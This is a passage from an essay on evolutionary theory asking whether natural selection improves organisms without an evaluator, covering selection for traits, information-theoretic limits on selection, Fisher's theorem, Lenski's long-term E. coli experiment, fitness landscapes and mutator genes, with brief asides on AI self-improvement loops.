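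Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, applies the same idea to individual deaths. Some animals might be badly camouflaged and also happen to have internal organs of an unusual colour. If a predator sees one and eats it, the outer colour caused the death and the inner colour didn't. We can work this out by studying predators and their prey, without mentioning evolution. The same holds for a thousand such deaths. If camouflage is inherited, the population changes without anything having to identify which colour was responsible. Godfrey-Smith argues that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object to treating selection as an agent but then ask how it could "see" a causal fact, as though it were something beyond the births and deaths.

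Ned Block and Philip Kitcher similarly replied that if dark colour helps moths survive, no further mechanism has to pick out colour from whatever accompanies it. Fodor answered that a telephone ringer is by definition something that incoming calls cause to ring, but an engineer still has to explain how the call makes it ring. He is right about ringers, and biology offers the same kind of explanation. A bird's eyesight, the light on a tree trunk and the moth's colour together explain why one moth died and another didn't. The details differ from case to case, as they do with telephones.

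Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that Sober's definition makes the theory circular. If "there was selection for pumping" just means that pumping caused reproductive success, then saying there was selection for pumping because it caused reproductive success explains nothing. This is correct, but biologists usually want to explain why nearly every animal in a population now has the trait. They can explain this by saying that pumping helped earlier animals reproduce and that their offspring inherited it.

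Their premise about laws is doubtful too. Sober offers a simple model by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Suppose 100 males and 50 females mate at random and have 200 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 2 offspring and females average 4. Parents who produce daughters will therefore have more grandchildren than parents who produce sons, provided that daughters and sons take the same resources to raise. This generalisation covers any population, real or imagined, that meets the conditions, so it supports counterfactuals. The selection pressure comes from the population's own mix of sexes, not from weather or predators. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that no general law covers the evolution of hearts, webs and long necks together. They may be right, but that matters little if particular causes are enough to make the counterfactuals true.

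One part of their argument holds. When two traits always occur together, selection cannot increase one without increasing the other. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 5% is so close to one that lowers it by 2% that organisms always inherit both. The pair has a fitness of 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03, so the harmful mutation will tend to spread along with the useful one. A geneticist who suspected this could separate the two effects with knockouts, disabling one gene, then the other, then both, and measuring how the organisms fare. In a population, one mutation occurs without the other only if another mutation or recombination happens to separate them.

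### Breeders and droughts

Darwin encouraged readers to compare natural selection to an observer. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, Lewontin quotes Darwin's description of it as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. Lewontin traces this idea to plant and animal breeders, who consciously choose which individuals will reproduce. Breeders judge value. Someone breeding sheep for wool has an idea of good wool, compares the animals with it and chooses which to breed accordingly.

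A drought and a breeder can nevertheless have the same effect on a population. If the breeder lets type B have twice as many offspring as type A, the average trait rises from 5 to 6.67, just as it does when a drought causes the difference. Free-riders also spread when a breeder does the selecting, as the curly tails and floppy ears show. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini use these animals to show that a breeder's intentions settle which trait was wanted. But the unwanted traits spread anyway, so those intentions don't explain which traits the population ended up with.

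Minds can also take part in selection without evaluating the result. Hospitals and farms that use antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, although nobody there wants resistance. Doctors use the drugs to cure patients, and the resistance that spreads makes patients harder to cure. Breeding is different because the breeder judges the worth of the animals themselves and uses that judgment to decide which of them reproduce.

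A breeder, unlike a drought, can keep an animal that would do badly in the wild, pass over a healthy one for a flaw in its coat, or plan a cross several generations ahead. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, treat such direction by intelligent agents as the most important difference between technological evolution and a typical Darwinian process. They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition will make AI systems selfish because AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Boudry and Friederich accept that it may meet them, but point out that breeding livestock for docility met them too. Engineers also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, so they can make larger changes than mutation usually does.

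Foresight requires predicting how a variant will behave. Moser and colleagues' gate needs a prediction of this kind because it must certify a program before the program replaces its predecessor. Natural selection needs no prediction because the variants are actually tried, and organisms die when they fail.

### How much information can selection supply?

Deaths can add information to a genome even if no one is reading it. Suppose half of each generation dies before breeding. In a very large asexual population, a particular genome's share can then at most double each generation, which happens if every copy survives. A specific sequence of 20 two-way choices occurs in about one random genome in a million ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576), so it needs 20 doublings to take over. Each doubling supplies one bit, the information needed to settle one two-way choice. Killing half the population therefore supplies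 at most one bit per generation, and killing three quarters supplies at most two.

Most selection supplies less. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure the strength of selection in one generation by

$$C = \sum_i q_i\,\frac{w_i}{W}\,\log_2\frac{w_i}{W}.$$

They call this the cost of selection, since it can be large only if some individuals leave many more offspring than others. It equals one bit when half the population dies and the other half reproduces equally. For types A and B, with relative fitnesses of 2/3 and 4/3, it is 0.08 bits.

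*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* names Motoo Kimura as one of the first population geneticists to treat adaptation as a way of obtaining information about the environment. In 1961 Kimura reasoned that raising a gene variant from a frequency of $p$ to 1 supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, or about 20 bits for a variant that starts at one in a million. This requires selective deaths, spread over many generations, that total about $\ln(1/p)$ times the population size, or about 14 times for this variant. Kimura assumed that a species could sustain selective deaths of about 0.2 times its population in each generation. The variant would then need about 70 generations, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, 500 million years of evolution supply roughly 100 million bits.

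This would fit easily into a human genome. Hledík and colleagues put the genome's maximum capacity at 6 billion bits, because it has about 3 billion positions and each can hold any of four nucleotides. They think the genome probably contains far less information, since much of the sequence is to some degree random.

In 2003 the physicist David MacKay compared asexual and sexual populations in a simple model with an unchanging environment. A genome has $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Parents produce twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half survives. In the sexual population, each offspring inherits each position at random from one parent or the other.

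MacKay found that the asexual population gains about one bit per generation at most, while the sexual population can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$. To see where the square root comes from, let $f$ be the fraction of positions that are good. If reshuffling makes the positions roughly independent, the number of good ones varies between individuals by about $\sqrt{G f(1-f)}$. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by a fixed fraction of this spread, which is about 0.62 once we allow for the variation that selection itself removes:

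$$\text{gain in good positions per generation} \approx 0.62\,\sqrt{G f(1-f)}.$$

With a million positions ($G$), half of them good, the first few hundred generations each add about 310 good positions. The gains add up to make every position good after about $2.5\sqrt{G}$ generations, or 2,500. By then the population has settled a million two-way choices, an average of 400 bits per generation. An asexual population gaining one bit at a time would need a million generations.

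The doubling argument doesn't apply to sexual populations, because recombination produces genomes that no survivor had. When two useful mutations arise in different asexual lines, the lines compete and one usually loses, but a sexual descendant can inherit both mutations. MacKay's assumptions are generous, though. Real genes sit together on chromosomes, their effects depend on one another, and many deaths have nothing to do with genes. The population must also be large enough to hold the necessary variation.

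Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit in 2022. They define the information in a population by comparing two sets of probabilities, one for how it would evolve with selection and one for how it would evolve without. If selection makes one particular nucleotide certain at each of $n$ positions where any of the four would otherwise be equally likely, the information is $2n$ bits. If a rerun under the same conditions would produce a completely different sequence, selection has supplied nothing. They proved that the information gained per generation cannot exceed, on average,

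$$k N C,$$

where $N$ is the population size and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Each birth involves a draw of one or two parents, and selection can bias every draw by up to $C$ bits. When half the population dies in each generation, the limit is $N$ bits for an asexual population and $2N$ for a sexual one. MacKay's average of 400 bits per generation would therefore need a sexual population of at least 200.

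The earlier calculations left out chance, and including it raises the limit far above one bit. In a population of 100, a new mutant with no advantage has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. Selection can make this certain in one generation by letting only the mutant reproduce. That supplies $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, which is one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection, which raises the mutant's chances only a little, can supply up to 100 bits per unit of cost in the same population, because much of the cost of strong selection comes from making the takeover faster rather than more likely.

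Weak selection on one position supplies very little information, but a trait can depend on thousands of positions. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, with recombination and continual mutation. Selection amounting to only 0.0012 bits per generation maintained 88 bits of information, although each position was barely distinguishable from one evolving by chance. Without recombination, the same amount of selection maintained less information.

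These limits and results apply to simplified models, and none measures how fast a wild species gains information. But they show that the feedback can be very crude. A death doesn't identify the gene that caused it or indicate what would have worked better. Most of the useful information comes from slight biases across many births.

### Must the information come from an intelligence?

Someone who accepts these rates can still ask how the information got into the environment. *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* relies on a "Principle of Conservation of Information", under which functional information can only stay level or decline unless a conscious intelligence adds more. The principle draws on mathematical work by William Dembski, a prominent advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks.

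*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* quotes Dembski's treasure hunt example. A hunter who digs at random on a large island finds the treasure with a small probability $p$, and a good map raises this to $q$. But the hunter first has to find a good map among many bad ones, and Dembski's theorem limits the probability of this to $p/q$. Looking for a guide to the maps doesn't remove the problem, because the hunter would then have to find a good guide among many bad ones.

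The bound is easy to prove. Suppose the maps do no better on average than random digging, which succeeds with probability $p$. If a fraction $r$ of them succeed with probability $q$ or more, their average success rate is at least $rq$, so $rq \le p$ and $r \le p/q$. On an island with 10,000 plots, at most one map in 5,000 can give an even chance of success. Such a map improves the search by $\log_2 5{,}000$, or about 12.3 bits, and picking one at random takes at least that many bits of luck.

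The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, similarly imply that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible landscape, meaning every way of assigning scores to the candidates. Suppose three plots in a row, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1. There are eight possible landscapes. A scores 1 in four of them, and among those four, B scores 1 in two and C scores 1 in two. A search that stays close to its successes therefore does no better on average than one that moves at random or away from them.

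Evolution does mostly try genomes close to those that have already succeeded, since most offspring differ only slightly from their parents. In 2007 the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that this is why the theorems don't apply. Averaging over all landscapes means treating the fitness of neighbouring genomes as unrelated, so changing one nucleotide would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence. The geneticist Joe Felsenstein has made a similar argument. We know real landscapes are different because every human child has dozens of new mutations and most children are healthy.

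Even modest correlation makes nearby search worthwhile. Suppose neighbouring plots have the same score 90% of the time, and 0 and 1 are equally common overall. If A scores 1, B has a 90% chance of scoring 1 and C has an 82% chance, compared with 50% for a plot picked at random, so one success is evidence about where to look next. Physical landscapes tend to have this structure because a small change in a protein usually makes a small change in its shape, and a slightly longer root reaches slightly deeper water. Some mutations do have drastic effects, but nearby search works as long as small changes tend to have small effects.

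The same reply works against the treasure map. Dembski's bound applies to someone who picks a map at random from a collection that is useless on average. Organisms live in a landscape already set by physics, chemistry and the other organisms present, rather than picking one from all conceivable landscapes. Dembski can ask why the physical world is so regular, but the theorem leaves that question open and doesn't show that a designer is the answer. The proof also doesn't refer to consciousness, and a reliable drought can improve the odds of finding deep roots as well as a person can.

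Selection can add information without anyone intending it, as the macaque virus that evolved resistance to a drug shows. The people who gave the drug intended the virus to decline, but the drug also made particular sequences much more likely to dominate the viral population. By the measure that Hledík and colleagues use, this is a gain in information.

The idea that searches redistribute information is still partly right. A plant population that never grew where good roots did better than bad ones could come to have good roots only by luck. The information in a population's genes about dry soil comes from dry soil. This supports the claim that improvement requires outside feedback, as the closed-loop experiments also did, but not the further claim that it requires a mind.

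### Is the environment an evaluator?

The case for calling a population an evaluator, even if its environment is not one, is that selection follows the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Selection multiplies the initial share of each type by its fitness and rescales in the same way, since $q_i' = q_i w_i/W$. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and the evidence is twice as probable under the second, their probabilities become one third and two thirds. The shares of types A and B changed by the same amounts. *Cells as the first data scientists* therefore describes populations of replicating things as performing Bayesian inference, without necessarily being conscious of it, and Frank writes that populations accumulate information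 about fitness.

But a record of success is not yet an evaluator, which must also act on the record. We can test for this by altering the record while leaving the candidates alone. In the University of Cambridge's self-improvement loop, a stored number represents each agent's worth. If someone raised the number for a poor agent, the program would be more likely to choose that agent as a parent, even though the agent's code had not changed. The flask of bacteria contains no such number. An experimenter could pour in more of the slower cells, which would change the proportions, but the slower cells would go on dividing slowly and would start losing ground again. (Where fitness depends on how common a type is, as with the sexes in Fisher's model, the proportions do affect who reproduces. They do so by changing the number of mates and competitors, and not by serving as an estimate of anyone's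 worth.)

The drought fails the same test, and in the short run there is little need for a judge of relevance. Depth mattered on the hillside because the water was deep, and outer colour mattered for Godfrey-Smith's animals because predators see surfaces. In each case the physical situation determined which differences affected survival.

Some environments contain an evaluator, such as a farmer who chooses which sheep to breed. A hunting bird is a less clear case, since it may judge which moth to eat but does not judge which moth should reproduce. Every environment provides outside feedback, because mutation does not control the rain or the predators. Natural selection therefore cannot be a counterexample to the claim that improvement needs outside feedback, but it can still be a counterexample to the claim that improvement needs an evaluator.

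## Does natural selection make anything better?

The counterexample argument starts from the premise that evolution improved organisms, so it matters what they got better at. Fitness is the obvious candidate, because selection favours types that have more of it. In 1930 Ronald Fisher published a theorem that seems to guarantee that fitness increases.

### Fisher's theorem

Fisher's fundamental theorem states that natural selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Additive variance is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of gene variants, ignoring effects that depend on particular combinations. In an asexual population whose offspring match their parents, all of the variation counts, and the theorem follows from the Price equation. If the trait in that equation is fitness itself, the selection term becomes

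$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,w)}{W}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{W}.$$

Types A and B had fitnesses of 1 and 2, which gives a variance of 0.25 and an average of 1.5. Dividing the variance by the average gives a predicted increase of 0.17, and the average does rise to 1.67 once two thirds of the population are B. A variance can't be negative, so this term can't be either.

Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out where this leads if fitness means population growth. Sharks and ginkgoes would have had to multiply far more slowly in the Triassic than they do today, and nobody believes that. The theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. Let $W$ be the mean fitness of the ancestral population and $W'$ that of the evolved one. Let $E$ be the environment when everyone is of the ancestral type, and $E'$ the environment when everyone is of the evolved type. Then

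$$W'_{E'} - W_{E} = (W'_{E} - W_{E}) + (W'_{E'} - W'_{E}).$$

Fisher's theorem concerns the first bracket, which compares the two types in the ancestral environment. The second bracket measures how the evolved type's fitness changes when its competitors are as good as it is. Fisher called this effect "environmental deterioration", which is a confusing name because the weather and the food supply may not have changed.

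Kokko's example has room for exactly two million individuals. At first, half are ancestors and half belong to an evolved type that leaves 1.7 descendants for every one an ancestor leaves. By the next count, there are 1,259,260 of the evolved type and 740,740 ancestors. Once the ancestors die out, each evolved individual leaves one descendant on average, as each ancestor did before the new type appeared. The first bracket is 0.7 and the second is −0.7, so mean fitness is 1 at the beginning and at the end.

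### Selection that lowers the average

The second bracket can also outweigh the first. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that organisms inherit their choice, meet at random and leave one offspring per point. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages $3x$ offspring and a defector averages $5x + (1-x)$, or $1+4x$. Defectors are ahead by $1+x$ whatever the mix, so they spread until they have replaced the cooperators. Meanwhile the population's average is

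$$x(3x) + (1-x)(1+4x) = 1 + 3x - x^2,$$

which falls whenever $x$ falls.

| Cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Fisher's theorem holds throughout. When 90% cooperate, the variance in fitness divided by average fitness is 0.11, and the average would rise by that amount if each type kept leaving as many offspring as before. But the share of cooperators drops to 84%, which leaves fewer of them for anyone to exploit, and the average falls by 0.07. Selection alone takes the average from 3 to 1, without any accident or harmful mutation.

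Kokko's biological example is competition between males. When one male fathers more young, others father fewer, and the total number of young depends more on the females. A trait that wins fertilisations but injures females can therefore spread even as the population produces fewer young, although Kokko considers it unsettled whether sexual conflict lowers population fitness overall. Cancer cells spread through a body in much the same way, harming it as they multiply.

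### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The best evidence that selection can produce sustained improvement comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium containing a little glucose, and the cells double between six and seven times before the next transfer. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can later thaw to grow descendants in competition with their ancestors. They measure fitness as the number of times the evolved bacteria double for each time their competitor doubles in the same flask.

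In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With $t$ for the number of generations, the hyperbola was

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431},$$

which can never exceed about 1.70. The power law was

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950},$$

which slows down but has no upper limit. Both matched the data reasonably well. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the early generations, though, the hyperbola underestimated the later gains and the power law predicted them accurately.

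In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both curves on 10,000 more generations. The remaining gains were small, so they ran more than 1,100 competitions against a strain from generation 40,000. They excluded three populations that no longer suited the assay, and mean fitness rose in all nine others.

| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Measured gain |
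|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

If anything, the power law predicted too little improvement. It doesn't lead to absurd speeds either, since it gives a fitness of only about 2.25 after a million generations.

The experiment is still running. Barrick (2025) reported in *Return of the coli* that the populations had reached 82,500 generations, and Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* (2026) describes the experiment as showing no sign of slowing down. At 80,000 generations, Barrick was "pretty sure" that fitness was at an all-time high, but left it to future competitions to show which population was fittest. The answer may depend on how fitness is defined. Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the earlier competitions in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*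 and found the same upward trend whether they calculated fitness per generation or per daily cycle, but the two measures ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point.

Genetic evidence also indicates that adaptation has continued. In *Discovery of positive and purifying selection in metagenomic time series*, Maddamsetti and Grant (2022) analysed data up to generation 62,750 and found that selection still favoured changes in genes that regulate other genes. But in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) disrupted every gene in turn and found that the supply of beneficial mutations had shrunk sharply over 50,000 generations, while the share of harmful ones had changed little.

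The bacteria have got better at competing for glucose in these flasks. Kokko cites evidence from the same experiment that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because the evolved cells are larger. Someone who wanted as many bacteria as possible would therefore prefer the ancestor.

Even so, this is improvement by a fixed standard. Lenski and colleagues argue that a mutation that only exploits current competitors shouldn't be expected to help against a distant ancestor, so steady gains against one reflect better adaptation to the constant parts of the environment. Those constant parts are the standard, and people set them by choosing the medium and the schedule. But the person transferring the cells takes 1% of them without assessing any, so the gains don't depend on an evaluator.

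### Peaks that take too long to reach

A genome of limited length has a limited number of possible sequences, and one of them must be the fittest, so the power law can't hold forever. Biologists used to assume that a population in a constant environment would soon reach at least a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation can improve. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed that reaching one can take far too long, even when nothing blocks the path to it.

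Selection can take an indirect route to a fitness peak. Suppose three genes can each be off (0) or on (1), and the genotypes 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110 have fitnesses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the other three have a fitness of 0. Starting from 000, only one single mutation raises fitness at each step, so selection moves through 001, 011 and 111 to the peak at 110. The peak is two mutations from the start, but selection takes four steps because the third gene has to switch on and later off again. With eight genes, the longest path of this kind has 98 steps, and the maximum roughly doubles with each further gene. With 100 genes, it exceeds $10^{29}$ steps, which is more generations than any lineage on Earth has had.

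The example assigns a fitness to every genotype by hand, but Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that exponentially long paths also occur in a standard biological model in which each gene's contribution depends on only two other genes. From some starting points, every uphill route is that long. If certain search problems have no fast solution, as computer scientists generally assume but have not proved, then no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on all of these landscapes, even if it sometimes goes downhill.

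In 2019 Kaznatcheev extended the argument to landscapes that have a single peak and a short uphill route to it from every point. On some of these, a population that acquires one beneficial mutation at a time still takes exponentially long to reach the peak, because neither the largest available improvement nor a random one reliably lies on the short route.

These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in nature. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) identifies a class of easy landscapes. Two genes count as connected if one can determine whether a mutation in the other helps or harms. If the connections form a tree, with no closed loops, a population always reaches a peak in a small number of improving steps, whichever ones it takes.

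Kaznatcheev also suggested a link to the *E. coli* experiment. On a hard landscape, the advantages of the available mutations can't shrink exponentially fast, so one would expect a slow decline like the power law. This may explain the bacteria's long rise in fitness, but the curve is weak evidence for it. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve on its own hardly distinguishes between competing models, including models in which mutations don't interact.

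### Beating the parent and losing to the ancestor

In the flasks, gains over recent competitors have added up to gains over the ancestor. This isn't guaranteed, because competition can be non-transitive, as in the game where paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but scissors lose to rock. In 1983 Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams reported that later types of yeast beat their immediate predecessors but did worse against earlier ones. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, suspect that these types belonged to separate lines living side by side rather than to a single line of descent.

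Buskirk and colleagues found a clearer case in a yeast population that had evolved for 1,000 generations. They isolated an early, an intermediate and a late clone and grew them against each other in pairs. The intermediate clone was 3.8% fitter than the early one, and the late clone was 1.2% fitter than the intermediate one. But the late clone often lost to the early one, especially when it started out rare, even though the two advantages would add up to about 5%.

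The cause was a virus that lives inside yeast cells and passes from mother to daughter. It makes a toxin that kills other yeast and also protects its host from the toxin. The intermediate clone had lost the toxin but kept the protection, while the late clone had lost both. Without the protection, the late clone was no worse off against the intermediate clone, which made no toxin, but the early clone could still poison it. When the researchers removed the virus from the early clone, the late clone beat it by 4.3% at every starting frequency. So the late clone's nuclear genes had improved, but it had also lost a defence that it didn't need against its recent competitors.

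Greig and Ono (2021) write in *Failure to progress* that two increases in fitness somehow made a decrease. About half of the 142 populations that Buskirk and colleagues tested had lost or weakened the toxin by generation 1,000, but only about a tenth had lost the protection as well. Such reversals may be unusual among organisms that don't fight with poisons. Lenski and colleagues cite hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one *E. coli* population, which showed no significant departure from transitivity. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, all but a handful of the strains isolated at the end did better than their own ancestors against a common competitor.

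### Simpler molecules and dead populations

Selection can also strip away most of what an organism could do. Sol Spiegelman's RNA experiments, which Lewontin used to show that selection doesn't require organisms, began with the genome of a virus that infects bacteria. In work reported in 1967, Spiegelman and colleagues repeatedly moved some of the RNA to a fresh mixture, allowing it less and less time to copy itself. The mixture already contained the copying enzyme, so the RNA no longer needed the genes for infecting a cell or building a viral coat. Shorter molecules took less time to copy. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length and multiplied much faster in the test tube, but it could no longer produce a virus.

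Some populations grow in ways that kill them. In 2018 Christoph Ratzke and colleagues described *Paenibacillus* bacteria that acidified their medium as they grew until the whole population died, which they called ecological suicide. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports that *Pseudomonas veronii* can drive itself extinct by making its surroundings more alkaline, although it grows better in acidic ones. Adding a buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, delayed the change enough for the population to survive. *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms* reports that significantly more cells of one such *Paenibacillus* species were alive after 72 hours if they shared the plate with a second species.

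These bacteria died out from their own growth within a few days, so evolution during the experiment wasn't the cause. Still, selection within a flask might not prevent such a collapse. A mutant that didn't change the acidity would live in the same medium as its neighbours and die with them, and if restraint slowed its growth, it would also be outnumbered before then. Evolution can also cause a collapse. In experiments on the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, cheating strains that relied on others to form spores spread until some populations died out. A population that goes extinct leaves room for others, but this helps only if some groups have survived.

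### Improvements that don't last

Outside the laboratory, conditions often change before an improvement can spread. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (2025), by Jianzhi Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, uses this to explain a puzzle about how genomes evolve. They estimate from large sets of laboratory measurements that about 1% of protein-altering mutations are beneficial, far more than biologists had thought.

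One beneficial mutation in a hundred is a lot, because beneficial mutations are much more likely than neutral ones to take over. In an asexual population of a million in a constant environment, a mutation with a 1% advantage takes over about 2% of the time, by the $2s$ rule given earlier, while a mutation with no effect does so one time in a million. So if one mutation in a hundred had that advantage, more than 99% of the mutations that took over would be beneficial. But in real genomes, most changes seem to have spread by chance.

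The Michigan model reconciles the two by assuming that a mutation that helps in one environment tends to do harm in others, which geneticists call antagonistic pleiotropy. Suppose a mutation raises fitness by 5% in one environment and lowers it by 5% in two others, and the environment changes every 80 generations. In a population of a million, the mutation would need about 280 generations in the first environment to grow from one copy to half the population. After 80 generations it averages about 50 copies, and 80 more in the next environment reduce the average to less than one.

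Over the long run, such a mutation is harmful on average. Jianzhi Zhang and colleagues say this distinguishes their model from an older one, in which the good and bad periods nearly cancel out. As a result, most of the mutations that take over are neutral, even though selection has been adapting the population to its surroundings throughout. The population repeatedly becomes fitter in its present environment, but it may be no better adapted after a million years than it was at the start, because its environment keeps changing.

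### Is there a trend towards complexity?

People who cite evolution as a case of self-improvement are usually thinking of a grander kind of progress, from bacteria to brains. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this trend could arise without selection favouring complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only spread towards greater complexity.

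Suppose many lineages start at the lowest possible level of complexity. At each step, a lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage on the lowest level stays there instead of moving down. After 100 steps, the average lineage is 7.5 levels above the lowest, and about one in a hundred is at least 26 levels above it. The lowest level is still the most common, much as bacteria are still the most common organisms. The average and the maximum have both risen, even though only lineages on the lowest level were more likely to move up than down.

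The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea called this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven one, and proposed ways to tell them apart. In a driven trend, the simplest forms should tend to disappear, and increases in complexity from ancestor to descendant should outnumber decreases. But bacteria have not disappeared, and when McShea compared the backbones of fossil and living mammals, he found that increases in complexity were no more common than decreases.

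The biologist Richard Dawkins, reviewing Gould's book, replied that complexity is the wrong thing to measure. He was interested in adaptations that accumulate over many generations, such as the parts of an eye, and credited much of this accumulation to arms races. Faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which favour still faster cheetahs. A stopwatch would show that both had become faster, but the cheetahs may not catch gazelles any more often than before, so an ecologist who counted only kills might see no progress. Kokko's equation describes the same situation, with gains against the old opponents and losses from facing the new ones.

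Gould and Dawkins can both be right. A passive spread explains why the most complex organism alive today is more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. It doesn't explain why the parts of a complex organism work together, because most ways of adding parts to an eye would not improve its vision. The counterexample argument requires only one real improvement, not a general trend, and biologists can measure the sharpness of vision without counting offspring. But even that improvement depends on circumstances. Greig and Ono note that animals that move into dark caves readily lose their eyes, because eyes use a lot of energy and there is nothing to see.

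## Can selection tune how much variation arises?

The mutation rate can itself evolve, because mutations can alter the enzymes that copy and repair DNA. But a gene that changes only the mutation rate does not directly benefit the organism that carries it. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection*, explains that selection can act on such a gene only through the later mutations it helps cause. Biologists call this second-order selection. Wagner considers it weaker than ordinary selection because it works only under restrictive conditions.

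### How a mutator spreads

A mutator is a genotype with a much higher mutation rate than normal, usually because a mutation has damaged a gene for DNA repair. *Changing Mutation Rates*, a page on the website of Lenski's long-term *E. coli* experiment (LTEE), gives figures for the bacteria in the flasks. The ancestor has about one new point mutation (a change to a single letter of DNA) in every 2,000 cell divisions, and a mutator with 100 times that rate has one in every 20. Harmful mutations far outnumber beneficial ones, but many mutations make no difference in the flasks, so the mutator's fitness is only about 1% lower than an ordinary cell's.

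This cost keeps mutators rare but doesn't eliminate them, because damage to any of a dozen or so large genes creates new ones. They might make up 0.05% of a population. Each mutator, though, is 100 times as likely as an ordinary cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over. If mutators are a share $f$ of the population and mutate $r$ times as fast as the rest, the chance that the next winner is a mutator is

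$$\frac{rf}{rf + (1-f)}.$$

With $r = 100$ and $f = 0.05\%$, this is about 5%. Bacteria in the flasks don't exchange genes, so the damaged repair gene spreads along with the beneficial mutation, which geneticists call hitchhiking. After 14 of these takeovers, or sweeps, there is about a 50% chance that at least one was by a mutator. Mutators are then hard to displace. At 1% of the population, they have a 50% chance of producing the next sweep, and at 50% of the population, they have a 99% chance.

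How much a new mutator gains from its extra mutations depends on how long it must wait for a useful one. Suppose sweeps come at random times, on average every $T$ generations, and the mutator's line shrinks by a fraction $c$ per generation relative to the rest. By the time of the next sweep, its expected size has fallen to about $1/(1+cT)$ of what it would have been without the cost. Because it also produces useful mutations $r$ times as often, its chance of taking over, relative to that of one ordinary cell, is about

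$$\frac{r}{1+cT}.$$

Suppose that one birth in a billion brings a mutation with a 10% advantage, and that a fifth of these mutations escape early extinction, as the $2s$ rule implies. Suppose also that the mutator has 100 times the normal mutation rate and 1% lower fitness.

| Cells in the population | Average wait for a sweep (generations) | Mutator's chance of taking over, relative to an ordinary cell |
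|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 500 | 17 times as high |
| 1 million | 5,000 | Twice as high |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | One fifth as high |

Making beneficial mutations ten times rarer has the same effect as making the population ten times smaller. In both cases, the mutator is at a disadvantage for longer before it gains a beneficial mutation.

Sex removes most of the mutator's benefit, because the beneficial mutations it helps to cause spread mostly without it. A mutation with a 10% advantage needs about 170 generations to grow from one copy to half of a population of 10 million. If the mutator gene is on a different chromosome, recombination separates it from half of the remaining copies in each generation, so after ten generations fewer than one copy of the mutation in a thousand still has the mutator with it. Even if the two genes are so close that recombination separates them only 1% of the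 time, only about 18% of the copies still have the mutator with them when the mutation reaches half the population.

### Why lower rates win near equilibrium

Mutators need a supply of beneficial mutations. When a population is already well adapted and its environment stays the same, theory predicts that selection will lower the mutation rate.

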